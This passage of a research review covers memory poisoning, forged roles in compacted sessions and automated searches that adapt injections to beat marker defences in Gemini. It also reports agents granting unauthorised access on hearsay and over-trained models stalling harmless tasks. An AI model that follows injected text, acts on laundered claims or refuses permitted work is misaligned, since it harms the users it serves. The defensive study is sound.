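| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Mem0 stored the instruction least often. It has a model extract facts from each session, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this step may drop some of the instruction. Condensing text can thus remove an attack as well as a label. In another test, the memory held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before the attack, and the agent carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the notes kept a record of their source, so these figures show how often planted text is stored and followed but not how often it loses its untrusted label.

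### Hearsay that becomes fact

A note can also omit the doubt that came with a claim. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with an agent that controls access to company resources. The agent can grant a request, deny it, or *escalate* it (pass it on) when it can't determine the person's clearance. A fictional employee, Alice, has only viewer clearance, but a casual message in an earlier session states that she is now an admin.

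Kwon stored the message in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which had a model rewrite it as a fact, and in a third store that kept each message word for word. By Kwon's measure, the two products laundered the claim in 100% of trials, and the verbatim store did so in none.

The contrast is less clean than the percentages suggest. Kwon describes this as turning a hedged remark into a confident fact, but the message in the main test was casual and stated the promotion outright, so there was little doubt to remove. The measure also counts a note as laundered if it gives Alice's clearance without any word attributing the claim to someone. The verbatim store puts "user:" before each message, which counts as attribution, so its score of zero was almost guaranteed. The main test therefore shows that the products dropped the speaker, but it is weaker evidence that they removed hedges.

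A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used claims that were actually hedged. Zep recorded a rumoured promotion as fact for 11 of 12 invented employees and dropped the named source of a claim for all 12. It never recorded "probably an admin" as fact, so the memory writer can evidently preserve some kinds of doubt while losing others.

The same failure can occur without an attacker. Kwon wrote sessions in which Alice really had been promoted but was later demoted. When the session mentioned the demotion, both products updated their notes and the agent granted no unauthorised requests. When the demotion happened elsewhere, the notes still described her as an admin, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. An earlier paper by Kwon, *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), found that a memory that keeps a wrong conclusion without its source can be worse than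 an empty one, because a model with an empty memory tends to abstain.

All of these test sets are small and built by hand. The staleness test had 16 requests per condition, the main poisoning test had ten planted messages with five requests each, and most of the others had between 6 and 15 scenarios. They can detect large effects but can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen in real use.

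### Confidence or source

To find out what the agent responds to, Kwon skipped the memory store and put the false claim into the prompt in different wordings. The table shows the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
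| Attributed to a "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| "Probably" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| "Rumor has it" | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kwon concludes that the agents followed confident wording whatever source it named, even a forged system of record. The second row is the best evidence for this. An unsupported statement by a user should count for less than an official record, but only Haiku 4.5 treated it very differently. The forged record is less informative because a flat statement had already reached the 81% ceiling set by the mix of requests, so the experiment couldn't detect any extra authority the forgery might have added.

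The pattern was the same in a second task, where an agent approved expenses against an inflated budget figure. Its share of wrong approvals was 38% whether the figure had no source, came from a user or came from a forged system of record. Kwon also reversed the first task, so that Alice was an admin but the memory gave her only a viewer's clearance. All three models tested denied her every legitimate request, so the effect isn't just a tendency to say yes.

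Some hedges worked better than others. "Reportedly" had no more effect than a flat statement on four of the five models. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B explained why they granted these requests, they never treated the word as a sign of doubt, and some of their explanations dropped it and simply called Alice an admin. An agent can therefore drop a hedge while reasoning, even when the hedge is in its prompt. Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of 19 cases that the claim was unverified, but still granted the request. The newer GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

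### Tags, distrust and a second source

The software could attach a warning to a note whose wording has become too confident. Kwon added an "unverified" tag to the notes from mem0. All five models wrongly granted 72% of requests without the tag, which was again the highest rate possible given the mix of requests. The tag lowered the rate to between 28% for Llama-3.1-70B and 52% for Sonnet 4.6.

A sentence stating that Alice's clearance was recorded but never verified reduced wrong grants almost to zero, and the tag worked much less well. Kwon attributes the difference to the fact that a tag leaves the confident statement next to it intact, whereas a hedged sentence changes the claim itself. That is plausible, but mem0's notes also gave a date for the promotion, which may have made them more convincing.

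Keeping the original message also did not fully solve the problem. With the verbatim store and no tag, Sonnet 4.6 escalated and made no wrong grants, but the other four models still granted 72%. Adding the tag lowered the average for all five models to 17%, compared with about 37% for the two products.

Kwon also gave the agents a stronger warning that the remembered clearance was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero on all five models. Kwon then repeated the test with a correct memory, and the agents escalated every request. The instruction had stopped them from using memory at all, without helping them distinguish good notes from bad ones. When the memory was correct, the milder "unverified" tag also led to needless escalation, at rates from 0% of requests on Qwen2.5-72B to 74% on Haiku 4.5.

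The agents did much better when they could check the memory against another source. Kwon gave three models a staff directory that listed Alice's true clearance and told them to verify the memory against it. They made every decision correctly and escalated nothing. They also followed the directory over a flat statement in memory with no warning attached. However, the directory was always right, and the prompt called it authoritative. The test shows that a reliable second source helps, but not what happens if that source is also stale or forged.

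Kwon also instructed the memory writer to keep any hedge or attribution in the original message. With hearsay, this lowered wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Confident statements stayed confident, and the agent still acted on them without escalating. The instruction therefore helps with honest remarks, but not when an attacker states a lie confidently.

### When the software drops the source

Program code can lose track of a text's source even if the model makes no mistakes. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* They built a memory system at IBM that lets agents learn from their own past runs. A model extracts short lessons from each run and merges similar ones into guidelines. Each guideline has metadata, including a *support count* of how many lessons went into it. The system uses this count to choose which guidelines to give the agent.

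An early version of the merging code rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields. It silently discarded everything else, including the support count and a tag that recorded how the guideline had been generated, which another team used. These fields were not trust labels, but the code would also have discarded any trust label missing from the list. Keeping a label outside the text prevents a model from rewriting it, but code that copies the record incompletely can still drop it.

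Other faults in the system were just as hard to notice. If the model listed the same lesson twice in one merge, the code counted it twice, which made the guideline look better supported than it was. In one product, the software never called the function that saves new memories, so the memory never grew. The team discovered this only after running a 50-task evaluation that found no significant effect of memory.

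An attacker can also exploit a fault in coding agents whose software turns message roles into plain text before summarising a session. Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that these agents recorded a forged approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of trials, compared with 0% for agents whose software kept the roles as separate fields.

Jayaram and colleagues fixed the lost support counts by making their preservation a rule that the code must satisfy. If $N$ lessons go into the merging step and guideline $i$ comes out with support $s_i$, then

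$$\sum_i s_i = N$$

An automated test now checks this rule, and if the model leaves a lesson out of a merge, the code carries it over unchanged. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, whose support counts still had to add up to 290. A similar test for source labels could require every note to keep a link to the text it came from. It would catch missing links but not wrong ones, just as the support counts would still add up if the model merged two unrelated lessons.

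## Models asked to label sources: how often the labels hold

The simplest way to prevent this loss is *self-labelling*, which means having a model state where a piece of text came from. In the supplier example, the agent would write next to the new account number that it came from an unconfirmed email. A developer can ask for this in one sentence of the prompt, without changing any software. However, the label is still an in-band trust tag, and the model writes it after reading the fraudster's email, which could influence what the label says.

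### Four conditions for a useful label

A label protects the later payment only if a model writes it ($W$), it names the correct source ($C$), it survives later rewriting ($S$), and the model that makes the payment acts on it ($A$). The chance that all four happen is

$$P(\text{protected}) = P(W)\,P(C \mid W)\,P(S \mid W, C)\,P(A \mid W, C, S)$$

These probabilities have to be measured on untrusted text, because that is where the label is needed. An average over all text can be very misleading. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 notes, 50 of them from fraudulent emails, and labels the other 950 correctly. Its overall accuracy is then at least 95%, even if it mislabels every note from a fraudulent email.

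| Step (invented numbers) | Fraudulent notes still protected |
|---|---|
| Note stored | 50 |
| Label written | 45 |
| Label correct | 40 |
| Label survives rewriting | 32 |
| Paying model acts on the label | 24 |

If the agent pays whenever no label stops it, it pays the fraudster in 26 of 50 cases (52%), even though 990 of the 995 labels it wrote (99.5%) were correct. Accuracy is high because of the honest notes, which hardly needed labels, and it doesn't reflect whether labels later disappeared or had no effect.

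Most published experiments measure only one or two of these conditions, and the experiments use different models and tasks, so multiplying their rates would not give a realistic estimate of the overall risk.

### Labelling memories accurately

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) comes closest to measuring how accurately a model labels sources. Its benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, starts from 50 recorded customer-service conversations and inserts a claim into each in two versions. In one version the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a tool result or the assistant and the user never adopts it. A later task requires a tool call that uses the claim. That call is correct if the user stated the claim and prohibited otherwise. Seven kinds of claim across the 50 conversations give 350 pairs.

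The first test measured whether instructions help the model that writes the memories. When seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to keep the claim but got no instructions about its source, 55.8% of the unauthorised claims ended up in notes that implied more authority than the source had. When the models also had to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, the rate fell to 9.9%. They kept almost as many claims as before, so the improvement didn't come from leaving claims out.

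A separate labelling step did better, matching the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories. Qwen3.7-Max read each finished memory along with the original conversation and picked the message that best supported it. Software then looked up that message's role and labelled the memory authorised if the message came from the user, attested if it came from the assistant, and unendorsed if it was a tool result. About 27 memories (0.6%) got a label that gave them too much authority.

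The task was easier than labelling sources from memory because the model had the whole conversation, with the correct role on every message, and only had to find the right message. Accuracy also varied between labels. The macro F1 score, which gives rare and common labels equal weight, was 91.7%. In an earlier validation run, the model's accuracy was 96.2%, but its macro F1 was only 77.5%. As in the invented example, many easy cases can hide errors on a few important ones.

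### Asking a model who sent a passage

A developer could also ask the model for the source only when it matters. Edelman and colleagues tried this to detect role spoofing. After a conversation, the user quoted part of an earlier message and asked the model whether the user had sent it. They tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B on 1,000 conversations per condition.

Neither model ever attributed part of a tool result to someone else in clean conversations, but both did so every time in conversations with forged turns. The models misattributed a passage exactly when it came from an injection that had fooled them. Their answers are therefore useless as source labels against these attacks, because a model that has mistaken an attacker for the user will also name the user as the source.

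When a model attributes injected text to the wrong source, the surrounding software can detect the injection, because it knows which text came from a tool and can flag any mismatch with the model's answer. But when the injected text also addressed the question about its source, Gemma misattributed almost none of the injections and Qwen only 25%. These modified injections still fooled both models, and in most trials the model named the correct source when asked even though it had followed the text as if it came from the user.

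This result weakens the case for self-labelling, because untrusted text can influence how a model labels that text's source, and a correct label doesn't prove that the model treated the text accordingly. Edelman and colleagues turned to role probes because of these weaknesses and because asking about every passage requires a lot of extra computation.

### Recognising text the model did not write

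A model that labels sources must also distinguish its own earlier statements from text that someone else put in its turn. Researchers study this with *prefills*, which are text inserted into the assistant's turn as if the model had written it.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. They forced each model to begin its reply with a compliant opening (a prefill), let it continue, and then asked whether it had intended the reply. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average.

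A low rate is only informative if the model does claim its own replies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measure a *recognition gap*:

$$\Delta = P(\text{claims reply} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claims reply} \mid \text{prefill})$$

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, 74.1 points, and still claimed 12.7% of its prefilled replies. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps. A negative gap means the model claimed prefilled replies more often than its own.

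Even a large gap may not mean that a model recognises its own writing. When Nguyen and colleagues used a harmless prefill unrelated to the request, the gap disappeared on the Qwen models but remained on the two larger Gemma models. They also edited six models to remove the activation direction most closely linked to refusing requests, which brought the gap close to zero on all six. Removing a random direction also narrowed the gap on some models, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation. Still, much of what looks like recognition seems to be a reaction to objectionable content, which would be little help with a false account number because it contains nothing objectionable.

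The models' answers also depended on which question they were asked. When asked whether anyone had tampered with their reply, the Qwen models with 8 billion or more parameters almost always said no, with or without a prefill. Fine-tuning on the question about intention widened the gap on every model from 8 to 32 billion parameters, but did not improve answers to the question about tampering. The fine-tuning also made most of the models more likely to comply with harmful prefills, by up to 28.6 points.

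Newer models make fewer false claims of tampering in some settings, but they still miss many real cases. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested models on everyday preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, to avoid harmful content. They kept only questions that a model always answered the same way, then inserted text that argued for the other option. When asked afterwards whether any of the assistant's text had been inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untampered conversation. With the most helpful prompt they tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

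Models therefore have this ability but rarely use it unprompted. In a test with 14 models and 2,772 items, models asked only to continue a conversation almost never pointed out that an assistant message had been replaced. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. Warning models in advance increased detection, but also made them more likely to deny having written their own text.

Models also relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. Some were more likely to label a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the test software had accidentally added to another model's messages, and removing the tags substantially changed its answers. Opus 4.6 labelled almost every coding session as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. A labelling system built on such judgments would sometimes mark a model's own work as foreign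 and miss text that was inserted.

### Labels in compacted sessions

A correct judgment about a source is lost if the next summary omits or contradicts it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, studied this in coding agents that compact their sessions. They recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, which they had set to compact locally. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message.

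The platform-held label is wrong here because the role field attributes the whole summary to the user, although a model wrote it from user messages, documents and tool results. The summary's wording is then the only evidence left of who said what.

The mistake can disable defences that depend on the user's request. One such defence, Progent, has a model read the request and write a *policy*, a list of the tools and arguments the agent may use. Progent then blocks every other call. It normally writes one policy per session, but Fei and colleagues had it write a new one for each request, because the fixed policy let agents finish only 7 of 60 follow-up tasks, compared with 41. After compaction, Progent treats the summary as the user's request.

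In AgentDojo's banking tasks, when the older GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, the new policy listed the attacker's account as a permitted recipient in 16 of 30 cases. When the identical summary came in as a tool result, the policy changed in none of 28 cases, so the difference came from the role.

A summary can limit the damage by marking the attacker's account, for example by calling it suspicious or stating that it did not come from the user. Among summaries that kept the attacker's account or other identifier, the policy named it in 7 of 230 cases with a mark and 349 of 536 without one. Part of this difference probably reflects other wording in the marked summaries. When Fei and colleagues added a single warning sentence to 150 summaries and changed nothing else, the share of policies naming the attacker fell from 61% to 39%, so the warning helped, but many policies still permitted the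 attacker's account.

Of 410 banking policies based on summaries that left out the account, 78 would still have allowed the attacker's transfer because they did not restrict the recipient.

### Marked instructions and unmarked data

The newer models that Fei and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, almost always marked injected instructions. Using the prompts that ship with Claude Code and Codex, they marked the attacker's identifier in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. GPT-4o mini had marked none of 26 in the banking tasks.

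The marks largely disappeared when the attacker's text contained no instruction. Fei and colleagues tried ordinary business prose, a bare account field and a notice that the user had asked the agent to act on. Across these, GPT-5.4 mini marked the account in 1 of the 38 summaries that kept it, and GPT-5.5 in 10 of 48. The models apparently mark text because it looks like an attack, rather than routinely recording where each fact came from.

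Another experiment gave the defence all the information it needed. The user first stated the landlord's account number, then asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Two models then wrote policies from the summaries and, for comparison, from the user's own messages. The table shows how often the attacker's account was marked in summaries that kept it, and how often the resulting policy would have allowed a payment to it.

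| Attacker's notice | Account marked | Allowed, GPT-4o policy | Allowed, GPT-5.5 policy | Allowed, user's own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a change of account | 10% | 86% | 43% | 0% |
| Bare account field | 9% | 96% | 76% | 0% |
| Contains an instruction | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the first two rows, policies written from summaries allowed the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-5.5. Both models used the same summaries, in which both accounts appeared and the attacker's usually had no warning. A better policy writer can therefore recover some of the distinction, but not reliably.

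The zero in the last column depends on the request. When the user instead asked the agent to do as the notice said, the policies GPT-5.5 wrote from the user's own words allowed the attacker's account in 4 or 5 of 40 cases, depending on the notice. Such a request leaves the decision to the document, so it gives the policy writer less information. More careful reading can't fully solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what any reader can achieve from the text alone.

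A permissive policy doesn't always lead to a payment: with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, the transfer to the attacker's account went through in 33 of 80 runs under the summary-based policy. The risk also exists outside simulated compaction. In live Claude Code sessions, summaries marked the attacker's account in 16 of 17 cases when it came with an instruction, but never when it appeared as a bare field in a landlord's notice. In 4 of 5 sessions with the bare field, the resulting policy would have redirected the rent.

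Fei and colleagues also cite a case with no attacker, in which a Codex user filed a bug report because a session summary had presented the assistant's own plan as one the user had authorised. Since 15 October 2026, the component of Codex that reviews risky actions has attributed summaries to the assistant.

### Whether the next model acts on the label

A label may make no difference even when it reaches the model that makes payments. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking their memory writers to include readable cues about each source. On the synthetic cases, the attack success rate rose from 86.7% without the cues to 96.7% with them when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, and stayed at 100% when Llama-3-8B did. On the AgentDojo cases, the rate for Qwen2.5-3B rose from 8.3% to 21.9%. They don't explain the increase, but notes written with more care about sources may also preserve more of the details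 an attack needs.

When a filter checked the notes for source cues before the agent could act, attack success fell to zero in all three of these settings, and the filter blocked none of the actions that users had confirmed. The same kind of filter did not help when the notes had no cues, so this defence needed them, but the agent did not follow the cues without outside enforcement.

Xu and colleagues also tried a self-questioning check, which infers from a memory's wording whether it came from outside, from the user's history or from a confirmation by the user. They tested it on 629 malicious and 97 harmless cases based on recorded AgentDojo runs. A permissive version, which accepted anything that seemed to be user history, let 98.4% of attacks succeed. A strict version, which required a confirmation, stopped every attack but also blocked every harmless task.

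The strict version failed because the notes didn't contain the evidence it required. In a small hand-built test where the text did contain a marker of its source, the strict version stopped all 11 attacks and allowed all 5 harmless tasks. On 3,680 web pages adapted from another benchmark, it again blocked everything, while the permissive version let 60.9% of attacks through.

Most of these tests used small models to write memories, so their results may understate what newer models can do with a label. In AuthMem-Bench, Zhan, Guo and colleagues gave seven recent models the same claims with different kinds of source information. The table shows how often the models took an action when the claim's source did not authorise it, and how often they took the same action when the user had stated the claim.

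| Information with the claim | Prohibited action taken | Authorised action taken |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| No source, general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Source stated in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| No source in the wording, correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the wording and correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With no source given, the models took prohibited and authorised actions about equally often, because they had no way to tell them apart. The general warning halved both rates, so it reduced how often the models acted but didn't help them distinguish the two cases. Stating the source in the wording helped a little. Only the separate authority label stopped most of the prohibited actions without also stopping the authorised ones.

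This seems to conflict with Kwon's finding that rewording a claim worked better than attaching an "unverified" tag. The difference may be because the labels carry different information. An "unverified" tag marks a claim as doubtful but leaves the model to decide how much doubt is too much. The AuthMem-Bench label classifies the memory by what it may authorise, which leaves less to judgment. Han's warning labels also worked mainly when they included instructions for the model. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

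The label's effectiveness also varied with the model reading it. GPT-5.4 mini took the prohibited action in 33.1% of cases when the label was correct but the wording gave no source, and in 13.4% when the wording also gave the source. The other six models did so in at most 1.7% of cases in both conditions.

Repetition may also weaken a label's effect. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes a pilot in which a small model answered 64 questions from records with source labels. It got 45 right. When five summaries that contradicted the correct record were added, it got 32 right, although the labels were still there. Seventeen correct answers became wrong and four wrong ones became correct. The pilot tested only one small model and a fixed set of contradictions, so it can't establish how common this is.

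### From writing to action in one system

Zhan, Guo and colleagues also tested the full sequence. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, Qwen3.7-Max labelled them, software stored the labels as metadata, and Gemini handled the later task. Without labels, the agent took the prohibited action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With the predicted labels, it never did. The labels did not reduce the number of authorised tasks it completed, which was 140 of 350 with labels and 139 without.

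The starting rate was low partly because Gemini had kept the unauthorised claim in only 139 of the 350 cases. It acted on 59 of those, or 42.4%. Only those 139 cases therefore test the labels, and the labels failed in none of them. If the cases were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

This is the best evidence that model-assigned labels can work, but the result depended on help from the platform. The labeller had the original messages with their true roles, and the stored labels didn't have to pass through another summary. In a longer-lived memory, the labels would have to be preserved through later merges. Jayaram and colleagues conclude from their own lost metadata that if one stage relies on a field, every earlier stage must preserve it.

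The test also had no attacker trying to mislead the labeller. No experiment here had a model tag its own output while an attacker tried to alter the tags, so the evidence on how well such tags would withstand a deliberate attack is only indirect. The closest is the self-attribution test by Edelman and colleagues, in which the injected text influenced the model's answer about its source. Xu and colleagues planted fake confirmation markers in outside text, and defences that judged authority from the text remained unsafe when they accepted those markers. However, the attacker in that test imitated a trusted label rather than changing one the model had already written.

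## Hardening the markers: escaping, delimiters, training and probes

If a model writes the labels itself, a forged turn can make it misidentify the speaker and write the wrong label. Developers have therefore tried to make the markers in the text harder to imitate, or to train models to ignore imitations.

### Escaping and re-encoding

Software can prevent untrusted text, such as an email, from producing a reserved token. Before the model receives the text, the software can tokenize each message separately, so that a typed marker becomes ordinary tokens, or it can escape or delete the characters that a marker needs. Both methods work only if the software knows which text is untrusted and catches every marker. The standard tokenizer option misses the tool markers of many models.

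Injected text can still imitate the markers. The forged turns that Edelman and colleagues wrote needed no reserved tokens, and they still worked more than 80% as often as requests from real users when placed in JSON tool results with escaped line breaks and quotation marks.

The code that assembles the text can also have faults. Edelman and colleagues found that AgentDojo's default test software was open to injection. For more than 60% of the pairs of user and attacker tasks, they could write an attack that succeeded before the agent did anything. They left these attacks out of their results.

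### Delimiters and interleaved marks

*Spotlighting* changes how untrusted text looks. In the system prompt, the developer explains what the change means and tells the model never to follow instructions in such text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft described three variants in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) and tested them on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an attack telling the model to reply with a single keyword. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 Turbo when the user asked for a summary.

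| Variant | Change to the document | Attack success rate | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50–60% | – |
| Delimiting | A fixed symbol before and after it | About 30% | An attacker who learns the symbols can write them too |
| Datamarking | A mark in place of every space | 3.1% | Text without spaces gets no marks |
| Encoding | The whole text in a code such as base64 | 0.0% | With a simple letter-swapping code, an attacker can write text that turns into the attack |

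A warning in the system prompt without any marks made almost no difference on this model. Datamarking did not lower its scores on four language benchmarks, but encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes. Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4, and at least datamarking for the rest. They advised against delimiters in practice. They also suggested inserting marks at random points between tokens, so that datamarking would cover text without spaces.

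Hines and colleagues compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice. Callers learned to imitate the tones and made free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but the researchers saw no straightforward way to do this with the language models of 2024.

Delimiters protect some newer models even less. In *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), wrapping every tool result in fixed delimiters changed the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma-4-12B and from 11.7% to 11.4% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Gemma's task completion rate without an attack also fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be chance, but neither model shows the halving that Hines and colleagues saw.

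### Attacks that adapt to the defence

How well interleaved marks work depends on whether the attacker has prepared for them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a version that spread control tokens through the untrusted text. The user asked Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar event containing text meant to make the model copy the user's passport number to a place the attacker could read.

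Three automated search methods generated the attacks. Actor-Critic has one model propose a text and another suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely. Tree of Attacks repeatedly rewrites the most promising texts and discards the rest. The searches developed fixed attacks against the undefended model and adapted attacks with the defence in place. The table gives the percentage success rate of the best text from each search.

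| Search method | No defence | Marks, fixed attack | Marks, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 18.0 | 82.4 |
| Beam Search | 98.6 | 13.0 | 64.8 |
| Tree of Attacks | 100 | 75.2 | 82.2 |

The marks appear to stop more than 80% of attempts with the first two fixed attacks. Most of that protection disappeared once the search could test its texts against the defence, which took about 1,000 to 25,000 queries.

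Attackers have defeated many published defences by adapting to them. Fixed test sets miss this because they cover only a few of the texts an attacker could write, so they can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong. An attacker doesn't need much skill to find a better attack than those in the test set. Shi and colleagues took an attack that worked in 4% of held-out conversations and randomly dropped vowels and changed capital letters, keeping the best version at each step. After 100 steps, it worked in 32%.

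Adaptive tests have the same limit, because no search covers every possible text. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three search methods, and in eight of the 24 combinations the fixed attack did better than the adapted one. Against a filter for improbable strings of words, for example, the fixed Tree of Attacks text succeeded 99.8% of the time and the adapted one 62.4%. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback without being any safer.

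Fixed tests can also overstate how well a defence works if its designers drew on the same attacks. Hines and colleagues lowered the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5% by adding to the prompt a few examples of injections being ignored. They distrusted this result because the examples and the test documents reflected the same knowledge of how people attack models.

A low attack success rate may even mean that the model has stopped answering. On an early version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, interleaved marks cut the success rate of one fixed attack from 97.6% to 3%, but the model returned an empty reply in 67.8% of those trials. On the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, where empty replies were rare, the same search method still succeeded 33.4% of the time.

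### Markers an attacker cannot guess

Hines and colleagues assumed that attackers would eventually obtain the system prompt, and therefore proposed generating a new marker for every call to the model. If the software draws $k$ characters at random from a set of $N$, an attacker who knows the method has a chance of

$$\frac{1}{N^k}$$

of guessing the marker. With five characters from a set of 30, that is one in 24.3 million. A leaked prompt doesn't help the attacker because the next call will use a different marker.

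This makes it practically impossible for an attacker to write the exact marker that ends the untrusted text. But a random marker works only if the model accepts only an exact match, and models often accept markers that merely resemble real ones, including some that attackers invent.

In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) compared several defences on Llama-3-8B, including random markers and ordinary delimiters. Each of these two did better on two of the four test sets: attack success rates were 15.8%, 2.1%, 12.1% and 26.6% with random markers, and 11.7%, 9.0%, 22.4% and 4.1% with delimiters. On the last set, which consists of maths problems, attacks succeeded more often with random markers than with no defence (17.2%). The attacks came from existing collections and could not have copied a marker generated later, so the comparison does not test the main advantage of random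 markers.

Unpredictable markers also don't survive a rewrite. Suppose the software puts the supplier's email between two random markers, and the agent saves a note with the new account number. The model writes the note itself, so the markers are lost unless it copies them. Interleaved marks disappear in the same way. Even if the model copies a marker, the next session will use a different one, and the old one will be meaningless.

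Using the same marker in every session would preserve its meaning, but would also give attackers time to learn it. The software could instead put fresh markers around the note each time it loads the note. But it would need to know that the note came from an untrusted email, and it can't determine that from the markers.

### Training models to resist injected text

Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions in tool results, whatever markers surround them. For Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues collected thousands of successful attacks, paired them with correct responses, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They left some tools out of the training data to test whether the resistance carried over to them.

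Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 92% of 1,799 prompts on that model, but on only 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers reran the searches against Gemini 2.5, Tree of Attacks reached 53.6% in an email task, whose tool had been in the training data, and 94.6% in the calendar task, whose tool had not. Beam Search reached only 4.2% and 0%, respectively. The training evidently made the model resistant to strings of random tokens, but much less so to fluent text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the second test.

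Adding a warning after the untrusted text lowered the figure from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning told the model not to reveal the user's private information, so it could also stop the user from sharing that information deliberately.

*SecAlign++*, another training method, adds a separate role for untrusted text to the chat template. It trains the model to prefer its own answer to the user's instruction alone over its own answer to the injected one. Training examples place the injection randomly before or after the genuine text, so the model can't rely on position, a shortcut that earlier role training had taught.

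Dhouib and colleagues argue that this kind of training makes models too likely to disregard tool results. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to change a password, and the service emails a verification code that the agent can read. The original model reads the code and finishes the job, while a trained model stops and asks the user for it. The original Gemma finished all seven harmless tasks of this kind, the version trained with SecAlign++ finished three, and the version trained with ordinary fine-tuning finished none. Because they chose these tasks to illustrate the failure, the results don't show how common it is.

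Their own method, RAISED, starts from the original model's behaviour on conversations without an attack. A frozen copy of the model writes its own tasks, solves them, and then writes injections for the tool results. A second copy learns to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid h_i')\big)$$

where $q_i$ is the frozen model's probability distribution for the next token in the clean conversation, and $h_i'$ is the same conversation up to that point, with or without the injection. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the second copy's distribution $p_\theta$ is from $q_i$. The model therefore learns to continue as if the injection were absent. Many of the tasks require it to act on genuine guidance in a tool result, so ignoring all tool results would not minimise the loss.

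| Model and method | AgentDojo, attack succeeded | AgentDojo, tasks done without attack | AgentDyn, attack succeeded | AgentDyn, tasks done without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 39.5% | 84.5% | 53.4% | 61.7% |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 1.0% | 45.6% |
| Gemma, RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 60.0% |
| Nemotron, original | 11.7% | 48.5% | 17.6% | 25.0% |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 4.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% | 22.2% |
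| Nemotron, RAISED | 0.5% | 50.2% | 1.9% | 25.0% |

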